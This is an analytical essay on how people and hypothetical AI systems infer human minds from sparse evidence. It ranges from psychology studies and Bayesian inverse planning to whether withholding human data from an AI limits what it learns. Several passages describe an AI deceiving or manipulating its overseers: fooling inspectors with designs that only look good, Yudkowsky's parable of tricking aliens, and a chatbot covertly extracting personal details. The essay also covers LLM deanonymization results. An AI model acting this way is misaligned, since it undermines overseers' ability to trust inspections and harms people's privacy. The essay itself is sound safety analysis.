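In 1992 Nalini Ambady and Robert Rosenthal combined 38 results from studies in which people judged strangers, for example on whether they were lying, after seeing up to five minutes of their behaviour. They called such a sample a *thin slice*. On average, the judgements correlated at 0.39 with the facts, which is roughly like putting people in the correct half of a group 70% of the time. Clips of less than half a minute worked about as well as clips of four or five minutes.

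A year later, Ambady and Rosenthal showed people silent clips of 13 university teachers, 30 seconds in total for each teacher. The viewers' ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with the end-of-term ratings from the teachers' own students. With so few teachers, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.36 to 0.92. The students' ratings were also impressions, so the viewers may only have noticed the same charm as the students. In 2017 Bob Uttl and colleagues reviewed studies of courses with several teachers and found that students learned no more from the highly rated teachers.

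People are worse at reading someone who is trying to mislead them. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of about 200 studies and found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

### Simulation and theory

One of the two main accounts of how people read each other is *simulation*, in which a person imagines being in someone else's situation, lets their own mind react, and assumes the other person reacts the same way. The philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each proposed this in 1986, and Alvin Goldman developed it further. If a friend is about to add 17 and 26, you can predict their answer by doing the sum yourself, without knowing anything about how minds do arithmetic.

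The psychologists Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman defended the *theory* account in 1992, in which people apply learned generalizations, such as that people look for things where they last saw them. Children seem to revise these generalizations as they grow. If a boy puts his chocolate in a cupboard and someone moves it while he is out, most three-year-olds expect him to look in the new place, while most five-year-olds expect him to look in the cupboard.

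The simulation and theory accounts make different predictions about a reader who is unlike the person being read. An intelligent creature that cannot feel pain would, if it relied on simulation, expect a cook to keep holding a hot pan. If it relied on theory, it could learn from a few observations that people drop hot pans, but it would have to learn separately that they avoid nettles and dread the dentist, unless its theory included something like pain. Simulation should therefore need little evidence but produce errors biased towards the reader's own reactions, whereas theory should need more evidence and produce errors wherever that evidence is thin.

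Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols objected in 1992 that if people predict others by simulating them, they should predict even odd reactions correctly, because they share them. In a 1975 experiment by Ellen Langer, people who had chosen their own lottery ticket wanted $8.67 on average to give it up, while people who had been handed one wanted $1.96. Few people who hear about the experiment expect this difference, which suggests that they are relying on a mistaken theory. But imagining a choice may not have the same effect as making one, and in 1995 Anton Kühberger and colleagues had trouble reproducing Langer's result. Goldman and many others came to accept that people use both simulation and theory.

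### Working backwards from a path

Whichever method people use, they have to get from what someone does to what that person wants. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose that observers assume other people choose fairly efficient ways to reach their goals, and then apply Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

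The model allows for imperfect planning. The probability of each action is proportional to e^(β × value), so better actions are more likely, and β determines how much more. If β is zero, people act at random, and an observer can learn nothing about their goals.

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes a student who leaves his office to buy lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks come to the campus, but it has only two parking spots, and the student can see only the nearer one, where the Korean truck is parked. He walks past it and around a building until he can see the far spot, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one.

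Suppose an observer considers all six possible rankings of the trucks equally likely at first. The student makes two decisions, and each time he has a 90% chance of acting in line with his ranking.

| The student's ranking | Chance of walking past the Korean truck | Chance of turning back from the Lebanese truck | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican, Korean, Lebanese | 90% | 90% | 64% |
| Mexican, Lebanese, Korean | 90% | 10% | 7% |
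| Lebanese first (two rankings) | 90% | 10% | 7% each |
| Korean first (two rankings) | 10% | 90% | 7% each |

One short walk raises the probability of the first ranking from 17% to 64%. If the student followed his ranking 99% of the time, it would rise to 95%. People who watched an animation of this path inferred the same ranking. They also thought the student had expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot, although it never appeared.

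Baker and colleagues compared their model's predictions with the average judgements of 16 people on 73 versions of this story. In a second experiment, people watched someone search for lunch and had to work out where three hidden food carts were. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with people's judgements.

| Model | What the student wants | What he believes | Where the hidden carts are |
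|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Assumes he already knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Assumes walking takes no effort | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Simple rule based on his movements | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The full model did best overall, but the simple rule was almost as good at predicting what people thought the student believed. The researchers left out five versions in which no rational person would have taken the student's path, so the first experiment provides little evidence about how people interpret irrational behaviour.

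The 2009 experiments used walkers in mazes, and the best model in each had a correlation of 0.95 to 0.97 with people's judgements. A model that allowed walkers to change their minds fit best in the first two experiments, but its correlation was only 0.54 in the third, where walkers seemed to be making a planned stop on the way. The best model there had a prior that included such stops. The observer therefore needs a good prior over goals as well as the assumption that people act rationally.

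The participants in these maze experiments believed they were watching intelligent aliens, which might suggest that they used a general theory of rational action. But they may simply have treated the aliens as human, much as Heider and Simmel's students treated the triangles. Baker and colleagues themselves propose that people use their own planning abilities in reverse, which would be a form of simulation.

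People can also draw conclusions about someone they never saw. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger give two examples in *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction*: an open door suggests someone left in a hurry, and a chewed pencil suggests someone was anxious. The assumption that people act efficiently can explain the door, since closing it takes time, but not the pencil, since chewing it achieves nothing. The observer has to know that anxious people chew things, from having done it or from having seen others do it.

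### Why behaviour cannot separate wants from mistakes

Now suppose the student likes Lebanese food best and Mexican food least, but always plans for the outcome he likes least. He would take the same path as before, walking past the Korean truck in search of the Mexican one, finding the Lebanese truck instead, and turning back.

This example may seem silly, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem is general. They describe a person with a *reward function* R, which represents how much the person wants each thing, and a *planner* p, which turns those wants into behaviour. The result is a *policy* π, which specifies what the person does in every situation:

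p(R) = π

An observer who knows π completely still has one equation with two unknowns. These are some of the solutions:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces π whatever the reward function is.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and plans perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do at each moment, and always picks the worst action.
- For any p and R that fit, the person has the opposite wants, −R, and a planner that aims for the opposite of what they want.

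The last solution works for the same reason that 12 is both 3 × 4 and (−3) × (−4). An observer who wants to help the person has a serious problem, because whatever the observer does is, under some reward function, at least half as bad as the worst possible choice.

Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring simpler explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. If we start with the shortest program for any pair of planner and reward function that fits the behaviour, a few more instructions can apply the planner to the reward function to get π, and a few more can turn π into any of the first three solutions. These absurd solutions are therefore nearly as simple as the simplest one possible. The opposite of a sensible solution is also nearly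 as simple as the sensible one, because it only adds two minus signs.

A sensible solution is probably longer, because it must also specify which actions are mistakes. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of what these people want would have to correct for this by the right amount in each case. Armstrong and Mindermann call this last part of their argument a conjecture.

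They also admit that simplicity depends on the programming language. A few extra bits can make a solution much less probable, but which solution needs them may depend on the language, so they are a poor reason to believe that a person wants one thing and not its opposite.

Daniel Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that simplicity may be enough, because the sensible solution might also be among the simplest. This could be true if the shortest program for human behaviour combines wants with a way of planning. Even so, the observer would need a reason to choose that solution over equally simple absurd ones.

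Another response is to add a weak assumption and learn the rest. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues trained a network to learn how a simulated person planned, in some cases starting from the assumption that the person was close to rational. This method inferred what the person wanted better than assuming the wrong bias did. But the network planned less accurately than a standard algorithm, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning how the person planned.

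The result matters less to an observer who only wants to predict behaviour. Every solution produces the same policy, so an observer who knew the whole policy could predict the student's lunch without knowing whether he enjoyed it. In practice, observers see only a few actions, and they can guess the rest better by assuming that people are roughly rational.

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people routinely judge each other's wants and mistakes, and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation.

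### Starting from one's own point of view

If people read others partly by simulating them, they should err towards their own view. Nicholas Epley, Boaz Keysar, Leaf Van Boven and Thomas Gilovich tested this in 2004. In some of their experiments, participants who knew whether an ambiguous message was sarcastic estimated how people who didn't know would interpret it. Their estimates were biased towards their own interpretation, more so when they had to hurry and less so when they were paid for accuracy.

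In the same year, Epley, Carey Morewedge and Keysar asked children and their parents to move objects for someone who could not see all of them. When an instruction also fitted an object hidden from the speaker, both groups looked at that object equally quickly, but the adults corrected themselves sooner. Both studies suggest that people start from their own view and then adjust it, usually too little.

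Starting from one's own view can be sensible, though. Robyn Dawes pointed out in 1989 that a person's own reaction is a sample of one from the human population. Someone who starts out considering every level of agreement equally likely, and then notices their own reaction, should expect the next person to share it with probability 2/3. Epley's participants were wrong because they knew something the others did not, which made their own reaction a bad sample.

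### Autistic and non-autistic people

In 2012 the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued that conversations between autistic and non-autistic people are difficult because each group misreads the other. He called this the *double empathy problem*. Psychologists had long attributed the difficulty to a deficit in autistic people. If Milton is right, two autistic people should understand each other about as well as two non-autistic people do, and mixed pairs should do worse.

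A 2020 experiment with 72 people found this pattern. Participants passed a story along a chain, and mixed chains lost details faster than chains of only autistic or only non-autistic people. Some of the same researchers then repeated the work with 311 people at three universities. In *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025) report that mixed chains did no worse than the others this time. The data favoured a model with no difference between types of chain by 7.9 to 1 for a fictional story and 125 to 1 for a factual one, or about three and seven bits of evidence.

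Rapport did not follow the predicted pattern either. On a scale of 0 to 500, storytellers in non-autistic chains rated their rapport 36 points higher than those in mixed chains, which a mismatch would explain, but also 33 points higher than those in autistic chains, where there was no mismatch.

The new study is strong evidence against a large effect of mismatch on retelling a story. It is also evidence against a general autistic deficit in communication, although autistic chains lost details of the fictional story slightly faster. But retelling a story may require little mind-reading, because the words carry most of the information. Crompton and colleagues cite other studies in which non-autistic people had trouble recognizing autistic people's facial expressions, and in which autistic and non-autistic observers each predicted their own group's movements better. Similarity may matter more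 for these judgements, though much of this research used small samples. The new study's participants also spoke fluently and had high average IQs, so the result may not apply to all autistic people.

### Understanding the gestures of apes

Graham and Hobaiter (2023), in *Towards a great ape dictionary*, tested whether people can understand the gestures of chimpanzees and bonobos, which are much less like us than other people are. They showed 5,656 people with no experience of working with primates 20 short videos of ape gestures, cut to hide the other ape's response. For each video, people chose one of four meanings, such as "Groom me" or "Climb on my back". They chose correctly 52% of the time, or 57% if they also read a line about the situation. Guessing would give 25%, so people would score 52% if they knew the answer to 36% of the questions and guessed the rest.

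This is impressive for people who had never learned the gestures. However, nearly two thirds of those who started the test dropped out, and those who stayed may have been better at it. Some videos also contained clues, such as visible food.

Graham and Hobaiter leave open why people did so well. Humans may have inherited an understanding of these gestures from an ancestor they share with apes. Alternatively, general intelligence may be enough when bodies and social goals are similar, especially if a gesture resembles the action it is meant to prompt. You hardly need inherited knowledge to understand a gentle push to one side, for example. Testing people on the signals of an animal with a very different body, such as an octopus, might help distinguish these explanations.

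The experiment also had to establish the correct answers without relying on human intuition. Researchers recorded which response from another ape made the first one stop gesturing, and took that response to be what the first ape wanted. *Primate origins of discourse-managing gestures* describes the "hand fling", which researchers saw five wild chimpanzees use 39 times. It meant "Move away" in 73% of cases and "Stop that" in the others. Interpreting this one gesture through theory instead of simulation took dozens of observations.

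### What a similar mind saves

In the earlier example of marbles in bags, one marble could be enough to predict the next with 95% confidence. Similarly, where people vary little, a person's own reaction can be enough to predict someone else's. An equally intelligent outsider has no human reaction of its own to go by, so with two possible reactions it has a 50% chance of guessing right. If it knows that people vary little, it can reach 95% by watching one person.

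A person may need only one fewer observation than an outsider to learn a given reaction, but this advantage applies to a great many reactions. An outsider would need to see how people respond to burns, jokes, insults and bereavement, or find rules that predict many of these responses at once. One such rule is that people act rationally, which would let an outsider interpret the student's walk almost as well as a person could. The outsider would probably need more separate observations to interpret chewed pencils. People have a similar head start in C-induction, where the aim is to do as other people do.

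A person's own reaction can also mislead them, as it misled Epley's participants. An outsider has no such reaction to correct for, so with enough evidence it might predict some people better than other people do.

However, observing more behaviour would not tell the outsider which actions are mistakes. People can partly rely on their own experience to recognise them. Someone who has spilled a cup of tea knows that they wanted to drink it, and can assume the same about others who spill theirs. An outsider could ask people what they wanted, but to learn from the answers it would have to assume that people are usually sincere and know what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that it could not derive this assumption from behaviour alone, because speech is also behaviour.

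## Whether an AI's priors could make a few traces of humanity informative

An AI that had studied physics, mathematics and engineering but almost nothing about people would be an outsider with no human reactions to go by. It would still come across a few traces of people, such as a unit of measurement, a comment in a computer program or a carelessly worded instruction. The argument that these traces could teach it a great deal about us has four premises:

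1. Learners whose priors are strong and fit their subject can learn a lot from little data.
2. A very capable AI could have priors as strong as those of a child learning a language.
3. Its priors would give a reasonable amount of weight to minds like ours.
4. The traces would be much more probable if people had the minds they actually have than if they had different ones.

There is plenty of evidence that a prior can reduce the amount of data a learner needs when it fits the subject. But in most of the examples so far, something had matched the prior to the subject. Languages adapted to the children who learn them, and BPL's designers knew that people write with pens. Human minds have not adapted to be easy for an AI to understand, and developers who withhold data about people are trying to prevent such a match.

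### Why developers might withhold the data

The AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant set out the case for withholding information about people from AI systems in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They wanted more research on systems that do not model how people think or what they approve of.

Their main example is an AI that designs a transport system for a new city. Engineers first test it on invented cities, and the designs look good to them. If the AI knows nothing about the engineers, their approval is fairly good evidence that the designs are good. If it has a model of what engineers approve of, it may have found designs that merely look good to them.

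Suppose one design in ten is good, and good designs pass inspection 90% of the time. If bad designs pass 10% of the time, half of the designs that pass are good. If the AI's knowledge of the inspectors raises the pass rate for bad designs to 60%, only one in seven of the designs that pass is good.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a software bug could make an AI pursue the opposite of its intended goal, which would probably be less dangerous if the goal was to solve puzzles than if it was to satisfy human preferences. An AI with a good model of human psychology could also more easily manipulate people or hide what it was doing. And a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

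They do not claim that these arguments are decisive, and they admit that an AI that knows nothing about people may be hard to make useful. They also point out that even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever made them. Keeping the AI ignorant is still worthwhile despite such leaks, because inspections become more trustworthy the less the AI knows about the inspectors. But how much the AI learns from a leak depends on its priors.

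### "That Alien Message"

Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is the best-known argument that a very intelligent learner would need little data. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars across the galaxy begin to brighten or dim, one every second. Each change gives one bit, so after a month and a half people have about 4.2 million bits, or half a megabyte.

They notice that the message is repetitive and arrange it in a grid. After years of work, many scientists think it is a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. Ten years later a second grid arrives, which turns out to be the next frame of a film, and physicists start working out how the objects move.

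Much later, people recognize that the film shows creatures with tentacles slowly trying to teach them the word for "rock". People work out the creatures' psychology, pretend to be stupid, and talk their way onto the creatures' internet. They then trick someone there into mixing chemicals that assemble into tiny machines. The humans in the story represent an AI, and the slow, trusting aliens represent us.

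Yudkowsky accepts that there are limits to what anyone can learn from data. On average, one bit cannot rule out more than half of the remaining probability. Repetition adds nothing, and a bit gives no information about anything it is uncorrelated with. But he argues that people who hear that a limit exists too readily assume it is low. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading theory.

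The story gives much less support to the idea that a few traces would reveal a mind. Three alien days last half a billion human years, so the half hour in which people learn the aliens' psychology and get onto their internet lasts about 3.5 million human years. If frames keep arriving once a decade, people see about 350,000 of them in that time, or 1.5 trillion bits. Many of these bits are redundant, but the aliens are also trying to teach people.

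The humans in the story also have a good prior about minds before the first star flickers. They know about evolution, language and deception because they have lived among other people and animals. An early commenter on the story similarly objected that Einstein could think as he did only because his brain had received rich data from the world since birth. An AI could get rich data from physics instead, but this would not obviously prepare it to recognize a lie.

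### What a falling apple can show

In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal examines the claim about the apple. He agrees that a superintelligence would learn a lot from the first few images. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, for example, the middle of its image moves more than the edges, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. But the AI would learn less and less from later frames, and after 2,000 frames of steady acceleration it would learn almost nothing from the next one.

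The film also contains hardly any evidence about why the apple falls. According to Newton, any two masses attract each other, but the attraction between two apples half a metre apart is billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze, so someone who saw them fall side by side wouldn't notice it. The apple might instead fall because the camera is in an accelerating spaceship, or because the ground pulls on everything equally. To prefer Newton's theory, the AI would have to suppose that an enormous mass lies just out of view.

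General relativity is even harder to detect, because its predictions for a falling apple are almost identical to Newton's. Astronomers found evidence for it in tiny irregularities in Mercury's orbit after many years of precise measurements. titotal also reveals that the apple and the grass in his example pictures are computer graphics, made by software that contains neither theory.

Some readers replied that general relativity might seem as simple as Newton's theory to an AI that knew enough mathematics. Its prior could then favour both, and it would not need evidence from Mercury's orbit to take Einstein's theory seriously. titotal accepted that general relativity may be simpler for someone who knows everything Einstein knew, but said that it is not simpler for someone who has seen only three pictures.

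Another reader pointed out that the laws of physics are only a small part of what the AI has to infer. It also has to infer that a camera took the picture, that the camera was on a planet, and that the planet has apples. An AI that prefers short explanations might therefore choose more complicated laws if they made the rest of the explanation simpler. A different reader thought the AI would need strong priors about what kinds of world to look for before it could infer even solid objects and Newton's laws.

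Both sides can be right about the apple, because considering a theory takes much less evidence than relying on it. Yudkowsky's claim requires only that the AI consider general relativity as a possibility. To manipulate someone, an AI would usually need to know which of its theories about that person was true.

One commenter on *That Alien Message* argues that a video of a falling rock seems equally likely to come from humans or from any number of alien species. If so, no viewer, however intelligent, could learn anything about human psychology from it. Someone replied that the correlation between the video and its makers' psychology may not be exactly zero, because the laws of physics limit what minds can exist and because somebody chose to film a rock. That is true, but the correlation could still be too weak to use.

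### What a poor fit costs

An AI whose prior gives little weight to human minds might still learn about them quickly. Suppose each trace is four times as likely under the truth about people as under any rival hypothesis, so that it provides two bits of evidence. The table shows how many independent traces the AI needs to bring the truth to even odds. The last column repeats the calculation for traces that each provide a hundredth of a bit.

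| Weight of the truth at the start | Traces needed at 2 bits each | Traces needed at 0.01 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1 | about 160 |
| 2^−40, or about one in a trillion | 20 | 4,000 |
| 2^−500 | 250 | 50,000 |
| 2^−1,000,000 | 500,000 | 100 million |
| 0 | the AI never gets there | the AI never gets there |

If an AI gave the truth a prior probability of only 2^−40 because it was almost certain of a false theory, it would confidently make wrong predictions about what people do for most of the first twenty traces.

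Twenty traces is not many, though, so developers who hoped to rely on a poor prior for protection would have to remove nearly all the useful evidence about people from the AI's training data. Removing 99% of a large collection could easily leave twenty good traces. Developers would get more protection if the remaining traces carried very little evidence or repeated each other. For example, an AI would learn hardly more about people from a million measurements in metres than from one.

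The bottom row would apply to an AI that could not represent a mind like ours at all. It is hard to know whether a real network has this limitation. Even a network that can represent such a mind still has to find the right theory among all the others before it can test that theory.

### Learning about people from text or from theory

The surest way to give an AI a prior that fits people is to train it on human writing. It can then learn a lot about a stranger from one sentence, just as the models given a Kalamang grammar could draw on what they had learned from other languages. But this defeats the purpose of withholding the data, because the AI has already learned about people in general.

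An AI might instead reason from general theories of evolution and of agents, meaning things that pursue goals. For example, the biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964 that natural selection tends to favour helping a relative when

r × b > c

where r is how closely the two are related, b is the benefit to the relative and c is the cost to the helper. For full siblings r is 1/2, so the benefit has to be more than twice the cost. An AI that knew this rule could expect people to favour their families before it had met anyone.

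The AI could also learn something from its own existence. Somebody built it, which probably took planning, communication and a lot of cooperation. One of titotal's readers argues that the AI could make a similar inference from even a single image, because something intelligent must have decided to make the image and show it to the AI. Another suggests that the AI would notice how inefficiently its makers had designed it.

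These inferences are plausible, but they are consistent with many kinds of mind. Hamilton's rule also applies to ants, whose workers mostly raise their mother's young instead of their own. Crows, octopuses and chimpanzees also evolved, and their minds differ greatly. To work out how much people care about a cousin, the AI would need to know both the rule and how human families live.

A general theory of agents has a similar gap. It suggests that people usually act to get what they want, but it may not be enough to identify their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that those mistakes can't be identified from behaviour alone.

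### Clues in technical data

The remaining possibility is that the AI would learn about people indirectly from technical data. People make such data for other people to use, so its conventions often reflect human bodies and habits. The table gives examples, with other explanations an AI would have to consider.

| Convention | What it suggests about people | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures have three colour values at each point | They have three kinds of colour receptor in their eyes | The values are coordinates or sounds |
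| Recordings have 44,100 samples a second, enough for pitches up to 22,050 hertz | They cannot hear much above that pitch | Their equipment could not record higher pitches |
| Numbers have ten different digits | They have ten fingers | They chose ten for some other reason |
| Long proofs consist of many short steps | They cannot keep much in mind at once | Short steps are easier to reuse |

The middle column is the obvious reading for someone who already knows people. An AI that did not know people would have to give the right explanation enough weight and then find evidence that distinguished it from the others. One of titotal's readers raises this problem for pictures and asks why an AI should interpret groups of three numbers as colours rather than as sounds or points in space. In *That Alien Message*, people see numbers in groups of four and immediately decide that the aliens have four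 kinds of colour receptor. Further study suggests that the numbers are not simply the colours of surfaces.

Several conventions together would be more informative than one. If the AI knew how light and sound work, it might guess that pictures and recordings leave out whatever their users cannot see or hear. It could then learn a good deal about human senses from the formats of a few files. It would probably learn much less from them about what makes people jealous.

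People have also tried to decode messages written by other people posing as aliens. The astronomer René Heller posted one online in 2016, which he describes in *Decryption of messages from extraterrestrial intelligence using the power of social media* (2018). The answers published by PHL (2016), a planetary research group, include the fictional senders' height (2.45 metres) and lifespan (180 years). The message could convey these facts because Heller designed it to, and because its readers shared his ideas about how to draw and label a picture.

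A later message was harder to decode. In May 2023 a European spacecraft orbiting Mars sent a mock alien signal as part of an art project. Volunteers took ten days to extract the message from the radio data, and a father and daughter took another year to decode it. According to ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024), the message was a picture of five amino acids, building blocks of proteins. The organizers then invited people to work out what the picture meant.

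Chemistry is the same everywhere, so a recipient could in principle recognize an amino acid without knowing anything about the sender. But knowing chemistry may not be enough to work out why the sender chose those five. Both messages were also easy cases in one respect, because humans wrote them for other humans to decode.

### What today's models can infer

Language models can learn a lot about a person from a short text. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. A hook turn is a right turn from the left-hand lane. Such turns are common in Melbourne, and GPT-4 correctly inferred that the writer lived there.

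About one person in 1,600 lives in Melbourne. If residents were 10,000 times as likely as other people to write this sentence, the odds that the writer lived there would be about 6 to 1. But for a reader who did not know where drivers make hook turns, the sentence would provide no evidence for Melbourne over any other city.

The researchers tested GPT-4 on 520 Reddit profiles, using their own careful labels as the correct answers. Its first guess was right 85.5% of the time across eight attributes, ranging from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex. Some attributes are easier than others, and even a random guess about someone's sex has a good chance of being right. The researchers then used a commercial tool to remove place names and other personal details. GPT-4 still named the writer's location correctly 55% of the time, down from 86%, so much of the evidence was in less obvious clues.

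GPT-4 seems to have relied heavily on what it had learned about the world. It did slightly better on harder labels, for which people often had to search the internet (84%), than on easier ones that took more reasoning (78%). There were fewer than 70 harder labels, so the difference may be due to chance.

More recent systems can sometimes identify the writer. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the website Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each user's posts to an AI that could search the web. It correctly identified 226 users and named the wrong person for 25. The researchers note that these users were much easier to identify than most because they had not tried to hide.

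In another experiment, the researchers matched Hacker News accounts to a large set of LinkedIn profiles, with settings strict enough that 99% of the proposed matches were correct. The system found 4.4% of the true matches when it picked the most similar profile, and 45.1% when a language model also reasoned about the best candidates. This is good evidence that a more capable reader can learn more from the same traces.

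But identifying someone takes little information. Singling out one person among eight billion requires about 33 bits, and Lermen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that postcode, date of birth and sex are enough to identify 87% of Americans. The AI in these experiments was choosing among people whose details were already online, so it did not have to work out what a person is or why people have jobs.

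In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues described Centaur, a language model that they had trained further on more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than existing psychological models did in nearly all of the experiments. But Centaur had learned from all these choices as well as the text that the original model had read, so its success is little evidence of what an AI could predict after seeing almost no human behaviour.

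### Missing facts and missing people

Two other experiments are closer to the situation of an AI with gaps in its training data. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model further on the distances between an unnamed city and various well-known cities. No single statement identified the city, but the model could afterwards name it as Paris and answer questions about it. A model may therefore still learn a fact after every direct statement of it has been removed from the training data.

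A few distances are enough to fix a point on a map, but the model had learned the city's name and what people eat there in earlier training. It had to connect the new evidence to a concept it had already learned. The method also worked less reliably with smaller models and with more complicated facts.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did much worse on questions about the missing subject, with no noticeable loss of other abilities. They also resisted attempts to teach them the subject afterwards with up to 300 million tokens of text. So the models had not filled the gap by reasoning from the other biology they had learned, but they could use the missing information when it appeared in their prompt.

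This is encouraging for anyone who wants to withhold data, but these models were far smaller and less capable than the leading models of 2026. A laboratory procedure may also be harder to work out from related facts than a general truth about people. Information about people is harder to filter out, because nearly every text has a human author. If an AI knew that somebody had removed a subject, it might also be able to infer something from the subject's absence.

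None of these experiments used a capable model trained without people in its data. Chess offers a very limited version of that test, because some programs have learned the game entirely by playing against themselves. In 2020 Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues checked how often one such program, Leela, chose the same move as a human player. The best version matched about 46% of people's moves. Maia, a similarly designed program trained on millions of human games, matched just over half.

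Predicting 46% of human moves is far better than guessing, since there are usually around thirty legal moves. A system that had never seen a human game could predict people fairly well because it played to win the same game. It was worse at predicting people's mistakes, and weakening it did not make it play like a weaker person. Maia needed examples of weaker players' games to imitate them. Chess also gives a program an unusually good start, since the rules define both players' goal.

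### General facts and particular ones

With a good prior, an AI could plausibly infer general facts about people from a few traces, such as that its makers live in groups, communicate, compete as well as cooperate, and cannot remember everything. Each of these would be true of many creatures that could build a computer. Under a reasonable theory of such creatures, each might have prior odds of 1 to 3 or better, so one or two good traces would be enough to infer it.

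It would be much harder for an AI to infer what people value, find funny or feel ashamed of. One of titotal's readers compares this to astronomy, where people can estimate what a distant star is made of but know nothing about the artistic tastes of any aliens who live near it. Those tastes depend on a long history with many accidents, and understanding how such histories work in general isn't enough to determine which one took place.

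Yudkowsky's own limit on evidence makes this more precise. Nobody has measured how much information a full account of what people value would take beyond what general theory predicts, but suppose it is a million bits. If the AI's traces contain 10,000 bits, then on average they leave at least 990,000 bits of the account open, however intelligent the AI is. At four bits per token, 10,000 bits is about 2,000 words of English, most of which would not be about their author's values.

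The account of what people want might be much shorter if a few principles explained most of it. An AI also wouldn't need a full account to do harm. In *That Alien Message*, people achieve a lot by pretending to be stupid, which requires only that the aliens tend to underestimate them. To get a bad transport design approved, an AI might only need to know that people get tired, trust whoever has been right before and dislike admitting mistakes.

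An AI that can talk to people can also get evidence beyond the traces in its training data. In a simulation by Staab and colleagues, a chatbot based on GPT-4 made friendly conversation while secretly trying to find out where its partner lived and their age and sex. The partner was also GPT-4, playing a person instructed not to reveal these things. The chatbot was right 59% of the time. The chatbot had learned about people from text, so it knew which questions to ask. An AI without that background would have to find out which questions were useful, but every answer would give it new evidence about people that it could use to choose the next question.
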